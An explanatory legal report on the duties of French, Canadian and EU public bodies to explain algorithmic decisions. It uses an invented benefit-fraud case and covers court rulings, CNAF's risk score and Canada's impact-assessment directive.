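# Laws requiring governments to explain algorithmic decisions: France, Canada and the Netherlands

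## What it means for a government to explain an algorithmic decision

Governments use algorithms to calculate taxes and benefits, rank applications and choose whom to investigate. Explanation laws require public bodies to tell people when an algorithm was used in a decision about them and, to varying degrees, how it worked. France made this a statutory right in 2016, and Canada imposed it on federal departments by directive in 2019. The Netherlands had no dedicated statute in 2020, when a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that linked government databases to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. The court did so largely because outsiders could not see how the system worked.

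"Algorithm" here covers much more than AI. In *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, uses a definition broad enough to include a spreadsheet that determines someone's entitlement to a benefit.

In an invented example, a family of two parents and two children receives a monthly housing benefit. The benefit agency's computer gives every file a risk score, which estimates how likely the file is to contain an error or fraud. This family's score is high enough to trigger a check. An official examines the file and finds that for eight months the mother earned 1,000 euros a month more than the agency had on record. The benefit falls by 25 cents for each extra euro of earnings, so the agency overpaid 250 euros a month. It sends the family a letter demanding 2,000 euros back.

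The agency could disclose several different things at this point, and laws that promise "transparency" often mean only one or two of them.

| Kind of disclosure | What the family would learn | What it would leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | An algorithm played a part in the decision | What the algorithm did, and with which data |
| Individual explanation | Which of their data the agency used, by which criteria and with what weight: the eight months of earnings and the 25-cent rate for the debt; for the score, perhaps three changes of declared income in one year | Whether other families get the same treatment, and whether the criteria are any good |
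| Publication of rules | The general rules, such as the 25-cent rate and the list of criteria in the score | What the agency had in this family's file |
| Source code | The program text, in which a programmer could look for departures from the regulation | The family's data and often the score's weights, which may sit in a separate file |

With the published rate and the mother's payslips, the family can recalculate the debt and catch a mistake. The source code would help them much less and is more useful to a journalist or researcher looking for an error that affects thousands of files. Notice gives the least information, but the family needs it first, since few people ask about an algorithm they have never heard of. The Defender of Rights receives few complaints about algorithms and says one reason is that people see the outcome but not the process behind it.

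### Written rules and learned weights

Two algorithms handled the family's case. The one that calculated the debt applies a written rule. A ministry chose the figure of 25 cents, a regulation records it, and a programmer entered it. The agency can trace each step of the calculation to a legal text, and the family can dispute either the text's meaning or the facts. Writing rules down for a computer can also make a decision clearer than it was before. The Defender of Rights gives the example of nursery places, which authorities may once have allocated opaquely.

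The risk score, suppose, came from machine learning. The agency takes files that officials checked in earlier years, marks those that contained an error, and runs a program that searches for the weights that best separate the marked files from the rest. In logistic regression, a common and fairly simple method, the result is a formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is a fact about the file, such as the number of income changes in the past year. Each w is the weight the program calculated for that fact, and b is a constant. The score is always between 0 and 1.

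Nobody chose those weights for a reason. If a recent separation raises the score, the agency can truthfully say only that, among the files it checked in the past, those with a recent separation contained errors more often, other things being equal. That pattern describes other families, and it may partly reflect whom officials chose to check in those years.

How hard a learned model is to explain depends a good deal on its size. The Defender of Rights warns that even the designers of learning systems "lose the ability to understand the logic behind the results produced". That warning fits deep learning, which runs data through layered networks with vast numbers of parameters. It seems too strong for a logistic regression with thirty variables, which an agency can print on a page or two. But even the small model lacks a justification for each weight like the one a regulation provides for the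 25 cents.

### Where the official comes in

A decision is fully automated if a system makes it with no human judgment in the individual case, as when a computer recalculates a benefit every month. A decision is partially automated if an official makes it, relying in part on an algorithm's output. The demand for 2,000 euros is partially automated because an official examined the file.

The label "partially automated" can overstate the human role in a decision. An official with a long queue and a warning flag on every file may confirm nearly all the flags, and the Defender of Rights questions how substantial the human involvement is in decisions that agencies describe this way. Some legal rights apply only to fully automated decisions, so agencies also have a motive to include a person as a formality.

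The agency first decides to check the family and then decides to demand the money. A letter that explains only the second decision leaves out why the family was checked. The agency could argue that the family owed the 2,000 euros whatever its score, but the score still matters because a neighbour with the same unrecorded earnings and a low score keeps the money. A check is also a burden when it finds nothing, since the family has to gather documents and may wait for payments in the meantime.

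### Why officials already owe reasons

The idea that a public authority must justify its decisions is much older than algorithmic decision-making. Since 1979, French law has required authorities to give reasons for unfavourable individual decisions. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires every decision to rest on sound reasons, and the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Baker* (1999) that fairness sometimes requires written reasons. Reasons let the person affected understand a decision well enough to contest it. They also let a judge check whether the stated facts are true and whether the rule covers them.

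*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats the explanation duties in European data protection law as an extension of the demand for justification that we make of human beings. People who distrust a private company's methods can often avoid it, but the Defender of Rights points out that users of public services have no such choice.

The old duty to give reasons has gaps when agencies use algorithms. It applies to the final decision, and the choice of whom to check usually counts as a preparatory step for which the agency owes no reasons. Courts also have difficulty reviewing a score from a machine-learning model. Judges test an official's written reasons against the law without examining the official's actual thinking, and a reason such as "files resembling yours contained errors" contains no legal rule for them to test.

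### The European rules

In France and the Netherlands, national law applies alongside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person explicitly consents, or where EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Governments will normally need an authorising law. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, includes monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose such a law may serve.

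Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require whoever controls the data to tell people about automated decision-making without waiting for a request. Article 13 covers data collected from the person, and Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere. Article 15 gives people the right to request the information themselves. All three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person.

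Lawyers have argued for years about what that phrase entitles people to. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding on its own. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes interpretations ranging from a very limited right to be informed to a full right to explanation. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), many scholars doubt that even a full right would achieve much, because many kinds of automated decisions fall outside the rules. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), both about private credit scoring, have answered part of the question.

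The earlier case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The Court held that producing a score is itself a decision where someone else "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The credit agency would then not have to provide information about its logic,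 and the bank generally would not have that information.

It is debatable whether this applies to a benefit agency's risk score. A poor credit score almost always ended in a refusal, while a high risk score leads to a check that may find nothing. The gap that worried the CJEU also does not arise here, because the agency that computes the score also takes the decision and holds all the information. The two situations are more alike if officials confirm nearly every flagged file, or if the agency suspends payments based on the score alone. An official examined the invented family's file, so unless the score itself counts as a decision, the GDPR's right to the "logic involved" probably does not help them.

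The later case concerned a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator turned a customer down because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy, yet the information the firm gave her pointed to very good credit. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same calculation over the surrounding year.

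In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of its result. The Court derived the content of this right from its main purpose, which is to let people express their view and contest the decision. They must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision and what procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse anyone from explaining it. For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The invented family, for example, could be told that their score would have stayed below the threshold for a check if their declared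 income had changed once last year instead of three times.

The EU's AI Act adds another right, set out in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It applies when a body bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes access to essential public services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear account of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an official was involved, whereas an official's involvement can prevent GDPR Article 22 from applying. However, the right is subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act also defines an AI system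 as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which seems to exclude a calculator that applies written rules.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. An amending regulation, published on 24 July 2026 according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), delayed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. The amended timetable, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since August. But the delayed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 86 can be read as referring directly to the list in Annex III,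 in which case people can already use the right. It can equally be read as depending on the delayed rules, in which case no system on the list is legally high-risk before December 2027 and the right covers no decisions until then. The amended text does not settle which reading is correct. The official version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also gives older high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, so an agency with a long-standing risk score could argue that it has until then.

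### The case against explaining more

Fraud investigators worry that explaining a risk score will help dishonest claimants avoid detection. If the agency announces that three income changes in a year raise the score, a dishonest claimant will report only two. This is a serious objection to publishing the score's exact weights, but a weak objection to publishing rules of entitlement, which people are supposed to know and act on. Telling a family after a check which factors counted in its own file also reveals far less than publishing the full list, although someone could collect many such letters and piece the list together. To protect fraud controls, a legislature can restrict GDPR rights under Article 23, provided the restriction respects the essence of those rights and is necessary and proportionate.

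Explanations may also expose a supplier's trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The drawback is that the family may have to go to a regulator or a court over a debt of 2,000 euros.

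When a decision follows a written rule, each explanation letter should cost little, since the program already holds the figures. The cost may be large for an old or bought-in system that nobody documented, though the agency would need to do much of the same work to find its own errors. Even if the parents find a letter baffling, an adviser or a judge can use it, and a legal aid office that sees forty such letters may spot a pattern.

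A clear explanation can still be false. The information given to the phone customer suggested that she had good credit, while the profile behind the refusal suggested the opposite. An Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet in breach in October 2019, but she was still trying to get that judgment enforced when the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

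## France: a statutory right to be told and to ask

On paper, French law gives the invented family more than the GDPR does, because its main right applies even when an official takes part in the decision. The Digital Republic Act (Loi pour une République numérique) of 7 October 2016 covers any individual decision that a public body takes "on the basis of" algorithmic processing, which on an ordinary reading includes partially automated decisions. French courts have read the phrase more narrowly, and people in the family's position have almost always lost when they relied on it.

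### What public bodies owe

The main right is in Article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration. A decision based on algorithmic processing must include an explicit notice saying so. If the person affected by the decision asks, the public body must also supply the rules that define the processing and the main features of how it applied them.

A decree of March 2017 fills in the detail. The notice must state the purpose of the processing and tell people that they can ask for more. The answer to a request must be intelligible and cover four items:

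1. how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
2. the data it processed and their sources;
3. its parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person's situation;
4. the operations it carried out.

This amounts to a full individual explanation. For the family, it would cover both the score and how the debt was calculated. The third item is more specific than anything in the GDPR, which does not mention weights.

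Other duties apply whether or not anyone has received a decision. Article L. 312-1-3 requires public bodies to publish online the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. Bodies with fewer than 50 staff are exempt. The 2016 act also confirmed that source code is an administrative document, so anyone can request it. A requester who is refused must apply to CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, before suing. CADA's opinions are not binding.

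All these duties have exceptions for protected secrets, including the prevention and investigation of offences. An agency that uses a fraud score can therefore argue that it does not have to give notice or disclose the rules. The Defender of Rights found in 2024 that many public bodies had not put their rules online as required, and that the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

### The changes of 2018

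The government's original bill did not require notice. The Senate added the requirement against the government's wishes so that people could use their right to ask in practice, according to *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), a study from the university at Créteil.

Two years later, senators saw that agencies were reluctant to comply and proposed voiding any decision issued without the notice. The government accepted the penalty but moved it to Article 47 of the data protection act, which applies only to fully automated decisions. The law does not specify what happens if the notice is missing from a partially automated decision. Ducros and colleagues argue that the 2016 text probably already allowed courts to annul both kinds of decision, and that the Senate only wanted to remove any doubt. But a judge can also infer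 that Parliament deliberately limited nullity to fully automated decisions.

The 2018 act also gave public bodies more freedom to make fully automated decisions. The Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation against the constitution, upheld the change on 12 June 2018 but set limits. A public body must control its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail and intelligibly how the algorithm handled a person's case. It cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation, or on one whose workings it cannot disclose without revealing a protected secret.

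This bar does not rule out all machine learning. A logistic regression does not revise its own rules if the agency trains it, checks the weights and then freezes them. The bar also applies only when a self-revising model is the sole basis for a decision, so an agency could probably keep using one as long as an official makes the final decision.

University admissions have their own exemption. Applicants use a national platform, Parcoursup, but each course ranks its own candidates, and some use an algorithm to help. Under a law of March 2018, institutions satisfy the duties of notice and publication if they tell candidates that they can ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for the decision. Parliament's stated aim was to protect the secrecy of the admissions panels' deliberations. A rejected candidate can therefore learn the panel's reasons without learning how an algorithm contributed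 to the decision. The Constitutional Council accepted the exemption in April 2020, on condition that institutions publish their criteria after each admissions round and state how far they used algorithms.

### What happened when people asked

In 2023 the Créteil researchers tested these rights by requesting information about 14 algorithms run by public and private bodies, including those used in metro turnstiles and in estimating the risk of tax fraud. For each algorithm, they asked for one or more of three things: the logic of the processing under data protection law, the rules under Article L. 311-3-1, and the source code. Six bodies gave a substantive reply, and five of those refused. Only the public employment agency, then called Pôle emploi, disclosed anything, sending the source code of a system that prioritises jobseekers' emails.

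Nobody obtained an individual explanation, a poor result given that the requesters knew exactly which articles to cite. However, fourteen hand-picked requests cannot establish a rate of compliance, and some went to private bodies, which had no duties under Article L. 311-3-1.

The researchers also wanted to study how CADA treats requests for source code, but could not because CADA had no adequate way to anonymise its opinions for release. One of the researchers filed a complaint about CADA with CADA itself. In January 2024, CADA gave itself a year to produce the older opinions, but it missed the deadline. Court cases were of little help either, as there were only two relevant judgments on source code in more than two years.

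### What happened in court

Ducros and colleagues searched the administrative courts' public database and collected 163 rulings on Article L. 311-3-1 from June 2022 to August 2024. Of these, 161 concerned welfare, mostly challenges to repayment demands like the one the family received. One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, acted in about 90% of the cases. He had practised technology law before specialising in welfare, and he added the missing notice to his other arguments for cancelling a debt.

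That argument succeeded once, by the paper's count. The paper's table also lists 66 cases in which the claimant won at least partly for some other reason, so the judges were rejecting this argument in particular rather than simply siding with the agencies. They relied mainly on two grounds.

One argument is that the score only selects whom to check. A sworn officer then examines the file, and the debt is based on what the officer finds. This argument has some merit, since the family would have owed the money whatever its score. If the court cancelled the debt because a letter did not mention the score, the remedy would have little to do with the wrong.

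However, the courts have not applied this ground consistently. In eight judgments, they said that the algorithm was not the "sole" basis of the decision, a word that does not appear in Article L. 311-3-1. In five others, including one from the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, they accepted that the article applies where a decision was based "in whole or in part" on an algorithm. In five judgments, the courts faulted claimants for not proving that the agency used an algorithm. That is hard to defend, because the claimants were complaining that the agency had not told them, and French courts do not normally require a party to produce evidence that only the other side holds.

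This ground also overlooks that software usually calculates how much a household should have received, even if the score has no bearing on the debt. The one successful case seems to have depended on this calculation. On 6 December 2022, the administrative court in Cergy-Pontoise considered a demand for the repayment of housing aid that did not mention an algorithm. The court held that an officer's investigation does not rule out also using a formula to determine what a claimant is entitled to or owes, and it found the demand defective in form. If applied generally, this reasoning would cover nearly every demand that a computer helped to calculate. But the local benefit office did not dispute that it had used an algorithm, which makes the judgment a weak precedent, and no other court in the collection followed it.

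The other ground, given in 37 judgments, is that notice is a mere formality. Many of them repeat the same sentence, that the law "only" provides for information to people who ask for it. This confuses the rules, which people have to ask for, with the notice, which must appear in the decision itself.

The courts' conclusion has a stronger justification than the one they give. Parliament prescribed nullity only for fully automated decisions. French judges also annul a decision for a defect of form only when the defect is substantial, and Article L. 311-3-1 is in the part of the code on access to documents, separate from the duty to give reasons. Ducros and colleagues answer that people who never hear of the algorithm cannot obtain its rules, so they lose access to part of the reasoning, and judges do not excuse a lack of reasons. This argument is convincing for the program that calculated the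 debt, but less so for the score, which is not among the reasons the family owes money.

Some claims fail on procedure before a court reaches either ground. A person disputing a debt of RSA, the French minimum income benefit, must first appeal to the authority, whose answer replaces the original letter. If the authority does not reply, its silence counts as a refusal. A court in Melun reasoned that a silent refusal cannot result from an algorithm, so the absence of a notice did not matter. Judges in Toulouse remarked that two claimants had not said they had asked for the rules. A claimant who asked first and then challenged the refusal would test the right more directly, but only one case in the collection began with a refusal of access to documents.

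The collection has gaps because the courts' database is incomplete and undocumented, and its search engine sometimes misses rulings. The concentration on welfare reflects one lawyer's practice at least as much as where agencies use algorithms. The courts might reason differently if the facts were different or a claimant challenged the score itself. Claimants almost never took their cases to the Conseil d'État. Ducros and colleagues attribute this to discouragement and the difficulty of getting legal aid there. Claimants who had already won on another point also had no reason to go further.

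### The family benefit fund's risk score

A group of associations has now challenged the score itself before the Conseil d'État. The score belongs to CNAF, the national family allowance fund, whose 101 local offices (CAF) pay benefits to 13.8 million households. CNAF long kept the model secret. In CADA's view, CNAF could withhold the version in use, but retired versions could be released. This distinction makes sense if the concern is that people will change their declarations to avoid a check, but it also means that outsiders can examine a model only after CNAF has stopped using it to select people for checks.

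Fifteen organisations, led by the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net, filed the challenge (no. 498440) on 15 October 2024. They had asked CNAF to stop using the score, and its director had not answered, which counted as a refusal. Their main arguments concern discrimination and Article 22 of the GDPR, so they could win without changing how courts read Article L. 311-3-1.

On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the source code of a new model it had begun using that month, including every variable and its weight. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes this as the fund's first such publication. The model is a logistic regression that identifies households likely to have been overpaid by more than 600 euros over six months. CNAF says it kept this type of model because people can see the effect of each variable.

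For now the model has two parts, because France began pre-filling claimants' income declarations in March 2025. One part uses 17 variables for the months before pre-filling, the other uses 11 for the months after, and the program combines the two results into a single weighted score. Both parts use income relative to the minimum wage, the average amount of benefits received, and whether the household includes a child over 19. CNAF left out nationality, gender, address, past checks and the use of its website. It kept the household's economic situation, which it calls unavoidable.

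The publication weakens the argument that a fraud score must stay secret to work. Claimants can hardly change their children's ages to lower their score. They can control one variable, which measures how often and by how much they correct the pre-filled income downwards. Publication could also harm honest claimants, because a cautious one who reads the list might leave an error uncorrected to avoid a check.

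It also does not tell any household its score, or whether the score is why an officer called. CNAF says it uses the model to target 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks its officers carry out on documents or in person, or roughly 160,000 a year. Other checks start from inconsistencies in a file, tip-offs or random selection. The police request several thousand more each year, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), which began a separate court case over that practice in November 2026. Without a notice, a household cannot tell which of these led to its check.

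CNAF and the claimants disagree about how much the score decides. The fund says the decision to check remains human, because officers also weigh other information and practical matters such as the route of their home visits. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants' reply to CNAF's latest defence, quotes the minutes of a November 2025 meeting of the fund's own ethics committee. Officers receive the files sorted by score and check those in the top 1% "almost exhaustively". That makes the score more like the one in the SCHUFA ruling, where banks nearly always followed a poor rating.

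The claimants also argue that if the score has no significant effect on who gets checked, it is useless, and the GDPR does not allow CNAF to process people's data for no purpose. But a score can determine which files are selected without affecting the people concerned seriously enough to meet the GDPR's threshold.

The discrimination argument draws on an internal CNAF study from 2025, which compares the 5% of households with the highest scores with all recipients in 2024. The claimants read it as showing that people who receive RSA, the in-work benefit, housing aid or the allowance for disabled children are over-represented among the highest scores, under both the old model and the new one. CNAF, as quoted by its opponents, replies that the study is unreliable. It also says that the targeting tends "by construction" to fall more on low-income households than on better-off ones, though less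 on those with no income at all. The claimants take this as an admission, since French law prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability.

Over-representation does not prove the claimants' case. RSA varies with income, so it creates many more chances of a large overpayment than a benefit that rarely changes, and even an accurate score would flag mostly poorer households. A court would need to know whether the money recovered justifies the burden on these households, and whether another method could do as well. The claimants say CNAF's own statistics show that other kinds of check are more effective. Because checks prompted by the score reached only about 1.9% of households in 2021, they also infer that the people officers check resemble the top 5%. That is plausible, but the study did not measure it.

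Publication has already given the claimants evidence for their case. CNAF's explanatory note lists each variable's odds ratio, which is e raised to the power of the variable's weight. A ratio above 1 means that the variable raises the score. The claimants argue that using a protected characteristic to raise a person's score is direct discrimination. CNAF answers that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that this does not justify using those facts to select people for checks.

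The old model, in use when the claimants sued, is still missing from the evidence. They say that CNAF's brief of 20 January 2026 still defended the secrecy of its code and did not mention the publication five days earlier. On 28 January, La Quadrature du Net requested the old model, which by then was a retired version of the kind CADA considers releasable. CNAF had not replied when the claimants wrote their answer.

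La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a press release of 20 January, called for a referral to the CJEU and announced that ten more organisations had joined the case. The association expected written arguments to close at the end of that month and a hearing to follow in the spring. The last confirmed stage is the claimants' reply, which La Quadrature du Net posted in February 2026. Neither a ruling nor a referral is confirmed.

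## Canada: explanation duties that rise with a system's impact level

Canadian federal departments must explain algorithmic decisions under an internal rule, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for the federal government, issued it in 2019. In some ways it is stricter than French law. A department must assess a system before launching it, publish the assessment, and explain many refusals without being asked. But Parliament never voted on the directive, and a breach does not by itself give anyone grounds to sue.

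### What an internal rule can do for an applicant

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the senior official in charge of a programme responsible for compliance. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allows. These measures apply to departments and their staff. A missing notice or explanation does not void the decision or entitle anyone to compensation.

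Someone refused a visa or a benefit can still challenge the refusal under ordinary administrative law, and the directive may help. In *Agraira* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada held that published immigration guidelines, although not law, had created a legitimate expectation that the government would follow the procedure they described. An applicant could argue the same about the directive. The argument seems stronger if a department posted no notice, which is a clear-cut failure, than if the applicant considers an explanation too vague. Legitimate expectations protect only procedure, so an applicant who won would normally get a new decision, which could be another refusal.

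The court's later ruling in *Vavilov* (2019) may matter more in practice. It requires that when an authority owes reasons for a decision, those reasons justify the decision to the person affected. If an officer relied on a score and cannot say why, the decision is open to challenge on that ground, whatever the directive requires.

### Scoring a system

A department's duties depend on its own answers to a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. As of May 2026, the tool has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, then publishes the later version on the government's open data portal.

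The risk answers can add up to 169 points. Data accounts for up to 55 of these and the impact on people for up to 52. The rest come from the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The mitigation answers, on matters such as consultation, audit trails and privacy, can add up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The resulting percentage determines the impact level.

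Suppose a federal department wanted to use the invented family's risk score, and its answers produced 90 risk points and 62 mitigation points. The calculation would be:

- mitigation: 62 / 77 = 80.5%, so the deduction applies
- current score: 90 × 0.85 = 76.5
- percentage: 76.5 / 169 = 45.3%, which is level II

With 61 mitigation points, the department would have 79.2% and get no deduction. The system's score would stay at 90 / 169 = 53.3%, or level III. One mitigation point therefore determines whether the system may make final decisions without an official. This can happen to any system with roughly 87 to 99 risk points.

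The tool also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is sensible for mitigation questions, where an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it is a mistake for risk questions, because a department that knows little about a system it bought can end up with a lower impact level than one that investigated. The algorithm section is worth only 15 points, about 9% of the total, while each impact level spans about 25%, so an opaque model does not by itself put a system in a high level.

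### What each level requires

The table combines the tool's current score ranges with requirements from the 2023 directive.

| Impact level | Peer review | Notice | Final decision | Special approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I (0–25%) | None | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II (26–50%) | At least one expert | Plain-language notice in every service channel | The system may decide alone | None |
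| III (51–75%) | At least one expert | The same, plus published documentation about the system | A human must decide | The department's deputy head |
| IV (76–100%) | At least two experts | The same as level III | A human must decide | The Treasury Board |

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first check the questionnaire to confirm the system's impact level, and the department publishes their report or a plain-language summary before launch. Peer review is a safeguard against departments scoring their own systems too low, but the directive requires it only from level II, so no expert has to check a system wrongly scored at level I. The department also chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest.

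Canada's notice comes before the decision and goes to everyone who uses the service. Applicants learn from a website, a form or a recorded message that an automated system will make or help make the decision. The French notice appears in the decision itself, so it is harder to miss and refers to the person's own case.

The explanation comes after the decision. At the lowest impact level, the 2023 text requires only that "a meaningful explanation is published for common decision results". This means publishing general rules, which may not cover an unusual case. At higher levels, the department must give the client an individual explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service or involves a regulatory action. The client does not have to ask for it, which removes the obstacle that blocked most of the Créteil researchers' requests in France.

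For the 2025 revision, the government proposed more precise wording. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, the duties were:

- **Level I:** publish how the system works in general, including its role, its input data and their sources, the criteria it applies, the results of any audits, and "the principal factors behind a decision".
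- **Levels II to IV:** publish the same information and, after a refusal or regulatory action, also give the client the reason for the decision. This includes the main factors behind the system's output, "such as a description of the decision tree, scoring or weights", and how officers used that output.

The adopted directive numbers its sections differently from this draft, so its wording may differ too. If it kept the explanation clause, that clause comes close to the four items in the French decree. The family would learn that three changes of declared income had raised its score, and that an officer had used the score to select the file.

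However, the individual explanation is due after a refusal or a regulatory action, and a check prompted by a risk score is not obviously either. A family that passes the check might get only the general notice. The family that owes 2,000 euros could argue that a repayment demand takes back a benefit and so amounts to denying it.

The department must also tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system meets its goals. If the department buys software under a proprietary licence, the contract must let the government test the program and bring in outside auditors. A supplier's trade secrets are therefore a weaker excuse than they were for the Austrian credit agency, although the government has this right of access, not the applicant.

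### What the revisions changed

The 2021 text scheduled a review every six months. The 2023 revision changed this to every two years and extended the directive to the government's own staff, covering uses such as hiring and security screening. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), the revision also required departments to publish the impact assessment and the peer review before launch, and strengthened the rules on explanation and bias testing. Existing systems had until 25 April 2024 to meet the new requirements.

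The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out proposals for 2025 on seven topics, including human rights, disability and banned uses of AI. To monitor compliance, departments would submit a signed statement before launching a system, and the Secretariat would publish an annual summary of these statements. The draft would also extend the notice requirement to systems at impact level I, require departments to record complaints and cases in which officials overrode the system, and end the exemption for parliamentary watchdogs such as the Auditor General.

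One proposal reduced transparency. The 2023 text required departments to release government-owned source code, with exceptions for secret material. The Secretariat wanted to drop this duty because the government had already rescinded its other rules on releasing code.

Later guidance confirms some of these changes. The assessment tool's May 2026 instructions refer to officials approving their assessments and to two reporting requirements, whereas the 2023 text had one. They also cite subsection 6.2.6 for access to proprietary software. In the 2023 text, that subsection contained the source code duty, which suggests that the duty has been removed.

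### Systems outside the directive

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) applies the directive to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes systems that don't use AI and systems that only give a score, summary or recommendation to an officer who makes the final decision. The guide's examples include estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction, and it treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision in itself.

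Canada's rules do not cover systems that only calculate an amount or apply a clear legal rule, because these do not replace anyone's judgment. For the invented family, the rules would therefore cover the risk score but not the program that applies the 25-cent rate. French courts have tended to do the opposite. They treat the score as a preliminary step, and the one claimant who won did so because a formula had helped determine the debt. The Canadian exclusion is reasonable as long as the program follows the regulation. If a programmer misread it, thousands of families could receive wrong demands from a system that never needed an assessment.

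The directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones that they have significantly modified since. Better analytical capabilities or a new group of clients count as significant modifications. Security patches do not count, nor does retraining that leaves the model's functioning much the same, so a department could retrain a 2019 model in this way every year without ever having to assess it.

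The directive covers about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding statute, which is a large gap because the agency pays the Canada child benefit as well as collecting taxes. A family with children may well deal with the agency more than with any department the directive covers. The directive also excludes the armed forces and national security systems, although under the guide, departments should still follow as many of the rules as security allows. A department that cannot meet a requirement may apply to an internal review board for an exception.

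### Immigration as a test

The scope guide lists eligibility and admissibility for entry to Canada as examples of administrative decisions, and it covers non-Canadian applicants abroad. The immigration department (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada) has used two very different kinds of tool on these applications.

In 2018 the department began using models to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. The models identify routine applications and approve their eligibility automatically, but an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible. Officers decide the remaining applications, and only an officer can refuse one. These pilots predate April 2020, but the department extended the sorting to visitor visa applications from all countries in 2022. The guide lists a change in the client population as an example of a significant modification, and sorting by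 machine-defined criteria as an example of a system in scope. The department has published an impact assessment for this system.

Chinook, also from 2018, is a spreadsheet-based tool that displays details of many applications from the case-management system in rows so that officers can process them faster. The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions, but the directive could still apply because the test is whether a tool assists an officer's judgment. Summarizing client information for an officer and combining information from several sources are both in scope. Rearranging fields from a single database is closer to clerical work, which is out of scope. The department has a better argument that the directive doesn't apply because Chinook predates 2020, provided it has not significantly modified the tool since 2020.

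The Federal Court considered Chinook in *Haghshenas* (2023), in which an applicant from Iran challenged the refusal of a work permit. He argued that a decision made with the software could not be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning affected the outcome. The court dismissed the case. It accepted that software had assembled some of the input but held this irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to review that decision for fairness and reasonableness.

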